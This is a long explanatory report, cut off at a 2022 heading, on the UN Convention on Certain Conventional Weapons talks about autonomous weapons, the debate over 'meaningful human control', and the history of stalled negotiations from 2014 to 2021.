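# The UN talks on human control over autonomous weapons: why binding rules stalled and what this predicts for AI autonomy

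## How the weapons convention works and what the talks are about

As of the end of 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator intervening. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), but they left open whether it would be legally binding (Reuters, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026).

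### A framework treaty and its protocols

The CCW exists to ban or restrict weapons that cause soldiers needless suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately. Its main text covers how states join, leave and add rules. The bans and restrictions are in annexes called protocols, each on one kind of weapon. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes the five protocols, and UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* gives the number of states that have accepted each one.

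| Protocol | Adopted | Main effect | Parties, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | Bans weapons designed to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect | 121 |
| II | 1980, amended 1996 | Limits landmines, booby traps and improvised bombs | 107 (amended version) |
| III | 1980 | Bans attacks on civilians with weapons designed mainly to burn | 117 |
| IV | 1995 | Bans lasers designed to blind permanently | 111 |
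| V | 2003 | Requires states to deal with unexploded and abandoned munitions | 99 |

The terms of membership are loose. Article 4 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) lets a state join by accepting at least two protocols and ignore the others. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, and only for the states that have. If two members go to war and only one has accepted a protocol, that member need not follow it toward the other unless the other declares that it accepts the protocol and applies it. A state can leave on a year's notice, but if it is at war when the year runs out, it must keep to the rules until the fighting ends.

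A protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore not bind the United States, Russia or anyone else who declined to join it.

The Convention has 128 High Contracting Parties, the treaty's term for states that have joined. They include the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Türkiye, Ukraine, Britain and France, so most of the governments with advanced weapons programmes belong to it. Iran and North Korea have not joined, and Egypt, Nigeria, Sudan and Viet Nam signed in the early 1980s but never ratified. The treaty covers only armed conflict, not policing. It originally applied to little besides wars between states, but a 2001 amendment, which 90 parties have accepted, extended it to civil wars.

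### Who can decide what

The High Contracting Parties meet every year, and roughly every five years they hold a larger meeting, the Review Conference. The treaty itself provides only that any party may request a conference after ten years without one. The parties chose the five-year interval later, at their first reviews, according to a United Nations record of the fifth Review Conference. A Review Conference can amend the Convention, consider proposals for new protocols and give mandates to subordinate groups. Annual meetings also have considerable powers, and the one in November 2003 adopted Protocol V.

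The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons ranks below both. The 2016 Review Conference created it to continue three years of informal meetings. Despite its name, its members are government delegations, and any party to the treaty can send one. States outside the treaty, international organisations and campaign groups may also attend, according to *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an overview by the technology-policy observatory Digital Watch. The GGE can discuss, draft and recommend, but it cannot create law or extend its own mandate.

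That task has never included negotiating a treaty. A negotiating mandate requires a body to produce a treaty text for adoption, whereas a discussion mandate requires only a report. The mandate that the parties gave the GGE in 2023 came close to a negotiating mandate. Under it, the group was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting the contents of an agreement that could become a treaty, a political declaration or something weaker. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, later told a preparatory committee that the GGE had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

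### Consensus and the veto

The parties to the Convention treat consensus as the rule on matters of substance, although the word "consensus" appears nowhere in the text. Under Article 8, states adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", a formula that Disarmament Insight (2011), a blog on arms diplomacy, called elliptical. The delegates of 1980 had adopted the Convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote, and later conferences made this a custom. Disarmament Insight pointed out that the rules of procedure for these conferences do provide for votes in some situations, such as when delegates want to overrule the president. Article 8 itself also lets a majority of the parties, if it includes at least eighteen, call a conference on a new protocol.

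In practice a decision passes if no party formally objects, so a single country can block it. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) blamed this rule for letting a few countries prevent progress on both autonomous and incendiary weapons at that year's Review Conference. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it isn't neutral, but nobody seriously disputes how the rule works.

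A protocol needs consensus at several stages. The GGE needs it to send a report to the parties, the parties need it to grant a negotiating mandate, and the negotiators need it to adopt a text. States can also object during the opening formalities of a meeting. In November 2024, Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting only if the other parties restricted the participation of observers, so the delegates met informally for all three days (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

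Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states that had said by August 2026 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft. Of these, 66 were CCW parties, just over half the membership. Under Article 8, that many parties could call a conference on a new protocol. But by custom the conference would need consensus to adopt one, so a single objection could block it.

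A state may have reason to block a protocol it could simply decline to join, because a treaty among other states can still harm its interests. Allies who accept the treaty may refuse to take part in operations with the banned weapon, the weapon may lose buyers, and a rule that enough states follow can over time become customary law, which binds states whether or not they signed anything. A veto prevents all of this within the CCW, but it has no effect on states that take the subject to another forum.

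### What makes a weapon autonomous

Autonomous weapons "select and apply force to targets without human intervention," according to *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, a June 2026 advocacy paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war. The GGE's wording is longer and took years to draft, but it covers the same two functions, choosing the target and attacking it. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks each target and fires. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and some weapons that meet it are more than forty years old.

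One of these is the Phalanx, a gun that the US Navy has put on its ships since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. Its radar searches the sky around the ship. When an object approaches with the speed and course of a threat, the computer tracks it, aims and fires. The crew decides when to switch on the automatic mode and can stop the gun from firing. The gun has a short range and shoots at objects, not people, usually over open water.

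The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, also meets the definition but works quite differently. It is a loitering munition, a small winged drone that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target. Before launch, its crew programs a search area and the kinds of radar signal to look for. The Harpy then flies to the area, searches for signals for hours if necessary, and dives into a transmitter that matches. Nobody approves that specific target. The crew knows the weapon will probably hit an air-defence radar in the area, but not which one, when, or who will be near it.

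The ICRC warns that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. This warning fits the Harpy well but the Phalanx rather poorly, because a crew that switches on a ship's gun knows within narrow limits where it will fire and at what. Much of the difficulty in writing rules comes from using one definition for both weapons.

Military writers usually sort weapons by the part a person plays in each attack:

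- Under *remote control*, a person selects the target and gives the order to fire, however far away that person sits. The crew of an MQ-9 Reaper drone works this way, watching video over a satellite link. The usual phrase is "human in the loop".
- Under *supervised autonomy*, the weapon selects and attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it ("human on the loop"). The Phalanx in automatic mode belongs here.
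- Under *unsupervised autonomy*, nobody can step in once the weapon is active ("human out of the loop"). The Harpy after launch is the standard example.

These labels describe how a weapon is used better than they describe the weapon itself. A crew can run the Phalanx so that a sailor must authorise each engagement. A remotely controlled drone can become autonomous and unsupervised if jamming cuts its link and its software continues the attack. Supervision also varies in quality. A missile flying near the speed of sound covers its last 1,500 metres in about five seconds, which leaves a supervisor little practical chance to use a veto. Supporters of new rules want "meaningful human control" over each use of force, a phrase that still has no agreed definition.

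### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others. The GGE agreed on this in its first report, in 2017. Most of the arguments in the talks are based on three IHL rules.

*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. How hard this is for a machine depends on the target. An air-defence radar's signal is good evidence of a military object, but a human outline on a camera is poor evidence that the person is a combatant and worse evidence of whether they are trying to surrender.

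*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The Harpy can detect a radar but not a bus that has stopped beside it.

The rule on *precautions* requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. If nobody can recall the weapon, they must do all of this before launch, based on what the commander can foresee for the whole area and the whole flight.

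These duties fall on people and states, and cannot fall on a machine. The GGE considered a statement to that effect in 2020 as a possible point of agreement, according to Digital Watch. The open question is how much a commander must know about a particular attack to meet these duties if the weapon determines the time, place and exact target.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty separate from the CCW's protocols, also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A state could in principle use this review to stop an uncontrollable weapon before any soldier received it. But each government reviews its own weapons by its own method and need not publish the result. The United States and Israel have not joined Additional Protocol I, although the United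 States reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. Reviewers also have to predict how a weapon will behave, which is harder when its software changes after the review or when its behaviour depends on surroundings in which nobody tested it.

The talks are about whether this body of law is sufficient. Some delegations have told the GGE that IHL already covers autonomous weapons and no further legal measures are needed. The ICRC accepts that IHL restricts these weapons but holds that it "does not provide all the answers", and it supports a two-tier approach. The first tier would prohibit weapons whose effects the user cannot predict and weapons that target people directly. The second would allow the rest, with limits on the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use. Under that scheme, a navy could presumably keep its Phalanx guns much as they are. The Harpy might also be allowed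 because it targets radars rather than people, but with a smaller search area and a shorter flight.

### How the subject reached the CCW

The push to put autonomous weapons on the agenda came from outside government. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. Nobody had built such weapons yet, and *Losing Humanity* cited predictions that they were 20 to 30 years away. It argued that they could not comply with the rules of distinction and proportionality, that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what they did, and that they would offend the "dictates of public conscience", an old standard in the laws of war that also appears in the CCW's preamble.

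In London in April 2013, a group of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to press for a ban on autonomous weapons. The following month Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, presented a report to the UN Human Rights Council. The report recommended that, rather than an immediate ban, each state declare a moratorium on testing, producing and using "lethal autonomous robotics" until governments had agreed on an international framework. Besides legal problems, it raised the moral question of whether a machine should ever hold the power of life and death over a human being, a question that would remain even if the technology worked perfectly.

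The Human Rights Council can adopt resolutions by majority vote, and its remit includes killings by police. The subject moved from there to the CCW in November 2013, when the CCW's parties, at an annual meeting under a French chair, agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts the next year on "emerging technologies" in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems. The experts first met in May 2014. The move put the subject before disarmament diplomats and military lawyers, in a forum where the major military powers were already members. It also limited the discussion to armed conflict and gave each of those powers a veto.

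## What "meaningful human control" could require

The phrase "meaningful human control" dates from April 2013, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began. Article 36, a British organisation that shares its name with the treaty article on weapon reviews, used it in *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British government policy. The paper compared two official statements. In March 2013 a defence minister assured the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had described a drone that looks for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and called it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensor data. The ministry considered this legal as long as the system properly assessed the principles of IHL.

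The two statements are compatible if "human control" means only that somebody launched the drone and gave it a mission. Article 36 objected that somebody always sets some parameters, even for a fully autonomous weapon, so a promise of control in that sense excludes nothing. It wanted a stricter promise, under which the people responsible for an attack would have to know the target area, why the system proposed a particular object, the aim of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. An operator would have to start the attack deliberately, and those responsible would have to answer for the result.

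### What the phrase adds to existing law

The full phrase was "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The last three words matter most legally, because the duties to verify the target, weigh the civilian harm and call off an unlawful strike all apply to an "attack". But the law does not fix how large an attack can be. One attack may include several strikes on several objects, and Article 36 (2016) warned that autonomy could lead armed forces to stretch the term. If it were read loosely enough, a month of autonomous strikes across a province would count as one attack, and a commander could meet every duty with a single decision at the start. National weapon reviews would not prevent this, because the reviewers would apply the stretched meaning too.

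A treaty rule on control would state explicitly that a person must judge each attack and that an attack must be small enough for a person to judge. The NGO Article 36 argued in 2013 that existing law states neither requirement.

UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, pointed out in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that many people who adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" dropped the words "over individual attacks". Without those words, it is unclear whether people must control the weapon, how it selects and attacks targets, or each attack. Proposals now differ mainly on whether a person must approve each attack, set limits before launch, or share control with everyone who designs, tests and commands the weapon.

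### A person approves each attack

The strictest proposal comes from the scholars Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell. Both insist that an operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack, according to *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). A munition that detected a radar would have to send its data to a person and wait for an answer.

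Such a munition would no longer be an autonomous weapon as the GGE uses the term, so this rule amounts to a ban. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion about the ethical view behind the rule. If a human must reason about every use of force, autonomous weapons are generally ruled out, except possibly against targets with nobody inside, such as incoming missiles. The exception matters to navies because a crew often has no time to approve each shot from a Phalanx gun.

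One argument for the rule is that it preserves a soldier's choice not to shoot even when the law would allow it. A weapon that fires whenever its sensor data match a profile removes that choice, however low its error rate, unless a supervisor has the time and means to override it.

### A person sets limits before launch

Under the ICRC's version, the user must complete the whole legal assessment before launch, because no person chooses the target afterwards. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the user must therefore ensure that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, throughout the area and period of activity, allowing for changes a reasonable person would foresee. Nobody can do this for an unlimited mission, so the number of possible outcomes has to be small.

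Hence the limits on area, duration and scale in the ICRC's two-tier approach. The ICRC also wants three more specific limits:

- The weapon may attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.
- The weapon may operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- A supervisor must be able to step in and switch the weapon off. If that is impossible, it must destroy or disable itself.

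The limit on target types exists because an object's legal status can change while a weapon is in flight. A warship remains a military objective throughout, but a civilian bus carrying soldiers to the front is one only while it carries them. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) uses the example of such a bus to argue that the GGE should restore the limit to its draft. The ICRC adds that armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons within such limits already.

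The 2020 study with SIPRI sorted the possible measures into controls on the weapon, controls on its surroundings (fences, warnings, closed airspace) and controls through supervision. One kind can partly make up for another. For example, if civilians might enter the area, a shorter flight and a live supervisor can restore some of the lost predictability. But Boulanin and colleagues doubted that the weapon's settings alone would be enough in most combat, and thought the law seemed to require human supervision "in all but the most static and predictable" environments.

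Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the user cannot finish the legal work before launch. In his view, the duty to verify a target applies to the actual object the weapon will hit. At launch the user has verified only a category, such as "radars of this type", so part of the duty remains until the weapon has found a particular radar.

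This creates a difficulty for the ICRC, which also holds that machines cannot make legal determinations. If both positions are right, part of the duty goes unmet when a weapon operates unsupervised. The ICRC has already rejected one reply a government could make, that the law requires only what is feasible and nothing more is feasible once the weapon is in the air. In the ICRC's view, choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a user from precautions that another weapon would have allowed.

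### Control through design, testing and command

A third group of proposals spreads control over many people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also report the view of the scholar Mark Roorda, who argues that armed forces preserve meaningful control if they follow NATO's existing targeting procedures, with proper planning and choice of weapon. In 2018 the GGE listed the points at which people can exercise control, from early research through testing and deployment to the assessment after an attack. The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is also compatible with this approach.

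The view that human control is spread across a weapon's design and use describes modern warfare fairly accurately, since no single person controls a missile strike from beginning to end. Its weakness is that an engineer cannot know who will be standing next to a radar several years later. Boulanin and colleagues accept that control begins in the design phase but hold that nothing done then can replace control at the point of use.

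Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft, provide the most careful foundation for this approach. They draw on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. They adapt this theory to machines as two conditions, both of which a system must meet.

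*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the facts had been different in a way that mattered to those people, the system would have behaved differently. The Delft philosophers illustrate a failure of tracking with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted them correctly only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A system can therefore do well in tests while tracking the wrong thing.

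*Tracing* requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who properly understood the system. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a commander who cannot see a munition's final dive can be responsible for it if they soundly understood how the weapon behaves when they launched it.

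On this account, an operator who presses a button without understanding the situation may lack control, and a weapon may be under human control even if nobody supervises it. The account is useful to engineers, who can test whether a system tracks the relevant reasons, but it is harder to use in a treaty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that people can disagree about whose reasons a system should track, and in war that disagreement can be large.

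### One munition, several answers

In a hypothetical case, a commander launches a loitering munition like the Harpy, with one warhead and a seeker that recognises one type of air-defence radar. The munition operates over 100 square kilometres of uninhabited desert for 30 minutes. The area and time are illustrative, because the ICRC names no maximum for either.

The danger is that the situation changes after launch. For instance, a column of refugees might stop beside a radar, so that a strike there would cause excessive harm. Suppose this happens on average once per 5,000 square-kilometre-hours, or once every five hours in an area of 1,000 square kilometres. If such events are independent, the chance of at least one during the mission is 1 − e^(−AT/5,000), where A is the area in square kilometres and T is the time in hours.

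| Area | Time | Area × time | Chance of at least one unlawful target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 30 minutes | 50 | 1% |
| 100 km² | 6 hours | 600 | 11% |
| 2,500 km² | 30 minutes | 1,250 | 22% |
| 2,500 km² | 6 hours | 15,000 | 95% |

The chance that the munition hits refugees is lower than these figures, because it may dive into a different radar. But the ICRC's test covers every strike the weapon could make, so a single unlawful target is enough to fail it. The table probably understates the risk of the long flights, because the commander's information about the area becomes more outdated the longer the munition flies.

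Under the ICRC's limits, the 30-minute mission over the small area would probably be acceptable if the munition destroyed itself at the end or a supervisor could call it off. The six-hour mission over the large area would not be acceptable. Negotiators would have to argue over the two cases in between, because no agreed threshold separates 1% from 22%. Terrain also matters. Article 36 noted that a user may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small piece of land.

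If a person must approve each attack, a munition that waits for an operator's approval passes whatever the area and time, and one without a data link always fails. If control can be exercised through design and command, all four missions could pass, provided that the developers tested the seeker in such conditions, the crew had the right training and a commander authorised the flight. Under the Delft account, much depends on the refugees. The commander would want to call off the strike because of them, but a seeker that detects only radar signals cannot respond to that reason. A person would have to do so instead, by keeping civilians out or by watching the area.

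Changing the target type has a larger effect than changing the area. Suppose the munition instead targets a model of utility truck, and the area contains 10 army trucks and 90 civilian ones of that model. If it attacks the first match it finds, the truck has a 90% chance of being civilian, and a smaller area or a shorter flight does not improve those odds. The ICRC uses a similar case, with fleeing civilians in the trucks, and regards an attack as illegal under existing law if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. A munition that targeted people would fail the ICRC's test regardless of area or duration.

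A weapon that can strike more than once raises the question of what counts as one attack. A drone might, for example, fire four missiles at four radars over six hours. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that the user must assess before activating the drone, but lets the user count the military advantage of all four together if they serve one operation, such as disabling an air-defence network. Article 36 would let the drone strike several objects within one attack, but would require a new human judgement before it began another.

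### When approval is only nominal

A rule that a person must approve each attack achieves little if the person approves everything. Article 36's two basic premises in 2016 were that force without any human control is unacceptable, and that someone who presses "fire" because a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, does not control the weapon.

Boulanin and colleagues reviewed research on automation and concluded that people supervise autonomous systems poorly, mainly because human attention is not constant. They described three ways supervision fails.

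Operators may trust the system too much, which researchers call automation bias. The more reliable a machine seems, the less its operators check it, especially when they have other tasks or several machines to watch. Operators may also trust it too little. The study's example is the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, in July 1988. Operators who have had nothing to do for hours may also be unable to grasp a sudden emergency in time. The study gives this as the cause of two incidents in the 2003 Iraq war in which American Patriot air-defence batteries hit friendly forces. Afterwards the commander in charge of the Patriots asked how anyone could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

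This evidence is limited because accidents have several causes, and a handful of cases cannot show how often a crew would approve a bad target. The SIPRI and ICRC review describes the direction of these effects but does not measure their size in weapons crews. Flight 655 is also ambiguous evidence, because people were in control and made the fatal mistake themselves.

Workload is easier to quantify. The robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke proposed a formula for safe staffing: one person per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer. If each warhead counts as a payload, one loitering munition needs three people and ten need 21. Armed forces that buy such weapons to save personnel will not want to staff them at that level. But if one operator handles 20 munitions and each finds a target within the same ten minutes, the operator has an average of 30 seconds per target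 to check the object, its surroundings and the likely civilian harm. The operator has even less time if requests for approval arrive together.

Besides requiring approval, a serious rule would therefore have to set a minimum amount of time and information for each decision and a maximum number of weapons per operator. Training and the task itself also matter. According to the same review, people stay more alert when they are searching for something than when they are watching a machine search.

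### Is the phrase too vague to be law?

The main objection to "meaningful human control" is that nobody knows what it requires. Its supporters partly agree. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), who favour the idea, wrote of a "constructive ambiguity" that makes dialogue easier but leaves the substance open. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, still found the concept relatively vague and contested among lawyers. This is a practical worry for governments, because a state that signs a treaty containing the phrase cannot be sure which of its weapons it has agreed to give up.

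Article 36 replied that "meaningful" is only a placeholder that states must define, and that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states defined them.

Supporters can also point out that IHL already depends on open-ended standards. Proportionality forbids "excessive" civilian harm, but no formula determines what counts as excessive. Article 36 observed in 2013 that deciding this takes a moral judgement, and that lawyers and governments disagree about what to weigh. The CCW's protocols on mines and incendiary weapons require "feasible" precautions, which they define only as those practicable or practically possible in the circumstances.

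The proportionality rule shows that a vague standard can be law. But under that rule, a commander knows to weigh expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage, whereas the word "meaningful" doesn't specify what to measure. A standard for control must also be clear enough for engineers to decide, years before anyone uses the weapon, whether to build in a data link or a timer.

States can write more exact rules when they want to. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts certain weapons only if they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each of which must detect and engage a single target object and be able to destroy and deactivate itself electronically. The ICRC's limits on area and duration could also include numbers, but the right numbers for a desert would be wrong for a city or an ocean. UNIDIR published 43 combat scenarios in 2026 to help governments work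 through such differences. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* explains that each scenario comes with detailed legal questions but deliberately leaves out answers.

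## The first decade in Geneva, 2014 to 2023

### Three informal meetings, 2014 to 2016

The first meeting of experts, from 13 to 16 May 2014, had no power to decide anything. Its French chair wrote the report and took personal responsibility for it, so no government had to agree with it. *Humanitarian arms control*, a chapter by Boulanin and Grip in SIPRI's yearbook, describes what the delegations wanted.

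Austria went furthest by proposing a moratorium, under which states that were developing autonomous weapons would freeze their programmes and other states would not start any. Spain thought this was premature because states had not yet agreed what the moratorium would cover. France opposed it outright because it might hamper civilian research on the same technology. The United States and Israel did not comment, and the proposal did not advance.

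The idea of meaningful human control got more support. Austria, Germany and Sweden held that nobody should delegate a decision to kill to a machine. *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, described human control as the meeting's main common ground. That description was generous, because the Czech Republic argued that weapons with better than human abilities could reduce casualties, and delegations did not agree on what "autonomous" meant. France took it to mean that a system needs no human supervision, which would presumably exclude a Phalanx gun supervised by a sailor. Sweden pointed out that autonomy is a continuum with no obvious threshold.

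At the annual meeting that November, Russia doubted "the wisdom of continuing the discussion work on this topic", but let the other parties schedule five more days of talks for April 2015. The 2015 meeting also ended with only a chair's report. According to the Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2015), whose ambassador chaired the annual meeting, the parties then allowed the experts to agree on recommendations by consensus. They did so in April 2016, and the main recommendation was to create a formal group.

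The Fifth Review Conference accepted this in December 2016. Under the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the new GGE would meet for ten days in 2017, chaired by the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill. Campaigners had some reason for hope, because earlier expert groups under the CCW had led to binding protocols, as Article 36's *States to start formal talks on killer robots in 2017* (2016) pointed out. But the date of the first session depended on the Convention's finances, and Digital Watch's calendar for that year lists only the second session, five days in November.

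### The 2018 proposal for a treaty mandate

In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile asked the parties to give the GGE a mandate "to negotiate a legally-binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions". The critical functions are selecting and attacking targets. The proposal stated the treaty's purpose but left its rules to the negotiators.

Germany suggested a smaller step: keeping the existing mandate but focusing it on options for an "Outcome Document". The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) sorts the delegations' ideas into four categories: a treaty, a political declaration, more work on human-machine interaction and existing law, and no new legal measures. At least one delegation wanted to cut the next year's meetings in half, to five days.

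The UN report does not say which states raised the objections, so the names come from campaigners. Reaching Critical Will reported that Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States had blocked anything beyond a discussion mandate. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed the same five and added that they had also opposed a political declaration. These sources are not independent, because the women's league that runs Reaching Critical Will belongs to the campaign. In *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban ‘Killer Robots’*, a report for *Arms Control Today*, Klare (2018) blamed only the United States and Russia. The UN report does confirm that the GGE recommended ten more days of meetings in 2019 under the old mandate.

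According to the Future of Life Institute (2018), a non-profit that publicised the campaign's case, none of the 88 countries at the annual meeting in November objected to further talks, but Russia alone succeeded in cutting them from ten days to seven. Digital Watch's calendar fits this account, with five days of talks in March 2019 and two in August.

### The eleven guiding principles of 2019

The delegations did agree on a list of principles. The GGE affirmed ten "possible guiding principles" in 2018 and added one in 2019, and the parties endorsed all eleven that November.

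The text adopted in 2018 states that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained" because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principle added in 2019 covers human-machine interaction, which, in Digital Watch's summary, "should ensure that the potential use of LAWS is in compliance" with international law, particularly international humanitarian law.

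Neither principle requires human control over an attack. A person must answer for the decision to use the weapon, but need not approve a target, watch the weapon or be able to stop it. The word "control" occurs once in the ten principles of 2018, in the phrase "a responsible chain of human command and control", which describes military hierarchy. The principles also set no limits on targets, area or time.

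Delegations had discussed control at length, and in a summary annexed to the 2018 report, Gill wrote that they "generally viewed human control as core concept" for the group's future work. He wrote the summary on his own responsibility, but the principles needed consensus. In 2019 the GGE agreed that human *judgement* is essential for lawful use. That is easier to accept than a requirement for control, because a commander can exercise judgement before launch and have no influence over the weapon afterwards.

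The long mission from the previous section shows how little the principles add. If a commander sends a loitering munition over 2,500 square kilometres for six hours, a human is responsible for the decision, and the crew has interacted with the munition by programming it. The state would still have to show that the mission complied with IHL, but that requirement predates the principles.

Another principle calls the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the subject. States that wanted to keep their veto could quote this against anyone who proposed moving the talks elsewhere.

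### The Sixth Review Conference, December 2021

The pandemic disrupted the GGE's work in 2020, and the group could not agree on a substantive report for that year. It then met for 20 days between August and December 2021, more than in any earlier year, to prepare recommendations for the Review Conference. Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, another chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, is the most useful account of these meetings because it cites UN recordings for individual delegations' positions.

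Support for a treaty was broad. Bruun's list of those who had called for binding rules includes the 55 members of the African Union, the Non-Aligned Movement, China, Pakistan, Brazil, Austria and New Zealand. The ICRC joined them in May 2021. *Areas of Alignment* (2021), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, reported that a majority of the CCW's parties supported a new treaty. None of this is a count of votes, because the African Union and the Non-Aligned Movement took positions as blocs, and some of their members had never joined the Convention.

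The GGE's Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, proposed that the Review Conference record the progress so far in a political declaration and give the GGE a new mandate to work towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems".

Both steps met objections at the group's last session, from 2 to 8 December:

- India, Türkiye and the United States said that the draft declaration went beyond what states had agreed, and wanted to base it on past consensus such as the guiding principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico replied that a declaration of that kind would ignore the progress of recent years.
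- The United States also objected that the word "instrument" suggested a preference for a treaty.
- Russia rejected the chair's plan entirely and asked the parties to renew the 2019 mandate as it stood.

The delegations had already disagreed in August and September about the standard for using these weapons. Most wanted "human control", but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those that opposed the term.

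By 8 December only a few paragraphs were left. One of them recorded that the group had considered different proposals and "no consensus was reached". The material for the declaration became a chair's summary, and the group made no recommendation about its own future.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) blamed the United States, Britain, India and Russia. Bruun's recordings support this for the United States, India and Russia, which each objected to the declaration or the mandate. For Britain, Bruun reports only a general reluctance to regulate early. Many delegations saw Russia as a major obstacle.

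The Review Conference opened on 13 December without a recommendation. Delegates negotiated a compromise in private and debated it in public on 16 December. In *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 12*, an observer's account for the women's league, Acheson (2021) wrote that nearly every speaker regretted the text but was willing to accept it if the others did. Austria called the argument that something is better than nothing "not very convincing". Palestine argued that delay is not neutral, since it gives developers time to keep working before any rules exist. The American delegation answered that disappointment was not the same as failure.

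The conference adopted the compromise, which dropped the words "negotiate" and "instrument". The GGE was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", including by taking into account "the example of existing protocols". The reference to protocols was of some use to the treaty's supporters because it kept a new protocol among the measures the group could discuss.

The GGE received ten days for 2022, half of what it had used in 2021. Most delegations had wanted 15 or 20.

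Press accounts disagreed about whom to blame. The Japan Times (2021) named Japan and the United States, while Arms Control Today's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* singled out Russia and the United States. Acheson, in *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia*, reported that the Russian delegation kept repeating "our position has not changed" on the last day, until the others had also deleted text on cluster munitions, mines and incendiary weapons. The recordings that Bruun cites show several governments resisting to different degrees. Russia opposed any new norms but would accept a non-binding manual, the United States promoted a code of conduct, and Japan was part of a larger group that warned against regulating too early. One refusal was enough to stop a negotiating mandate, so the outcome alone cannot show whether Japan's resistance mattered.

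Sixteen states, including Germany, Italy, Brazil and South Africa, complained about the process in a joint statement. They said that those who invoke a veto should do so "responsibly and seldom".

### The procedural disputes of 2022

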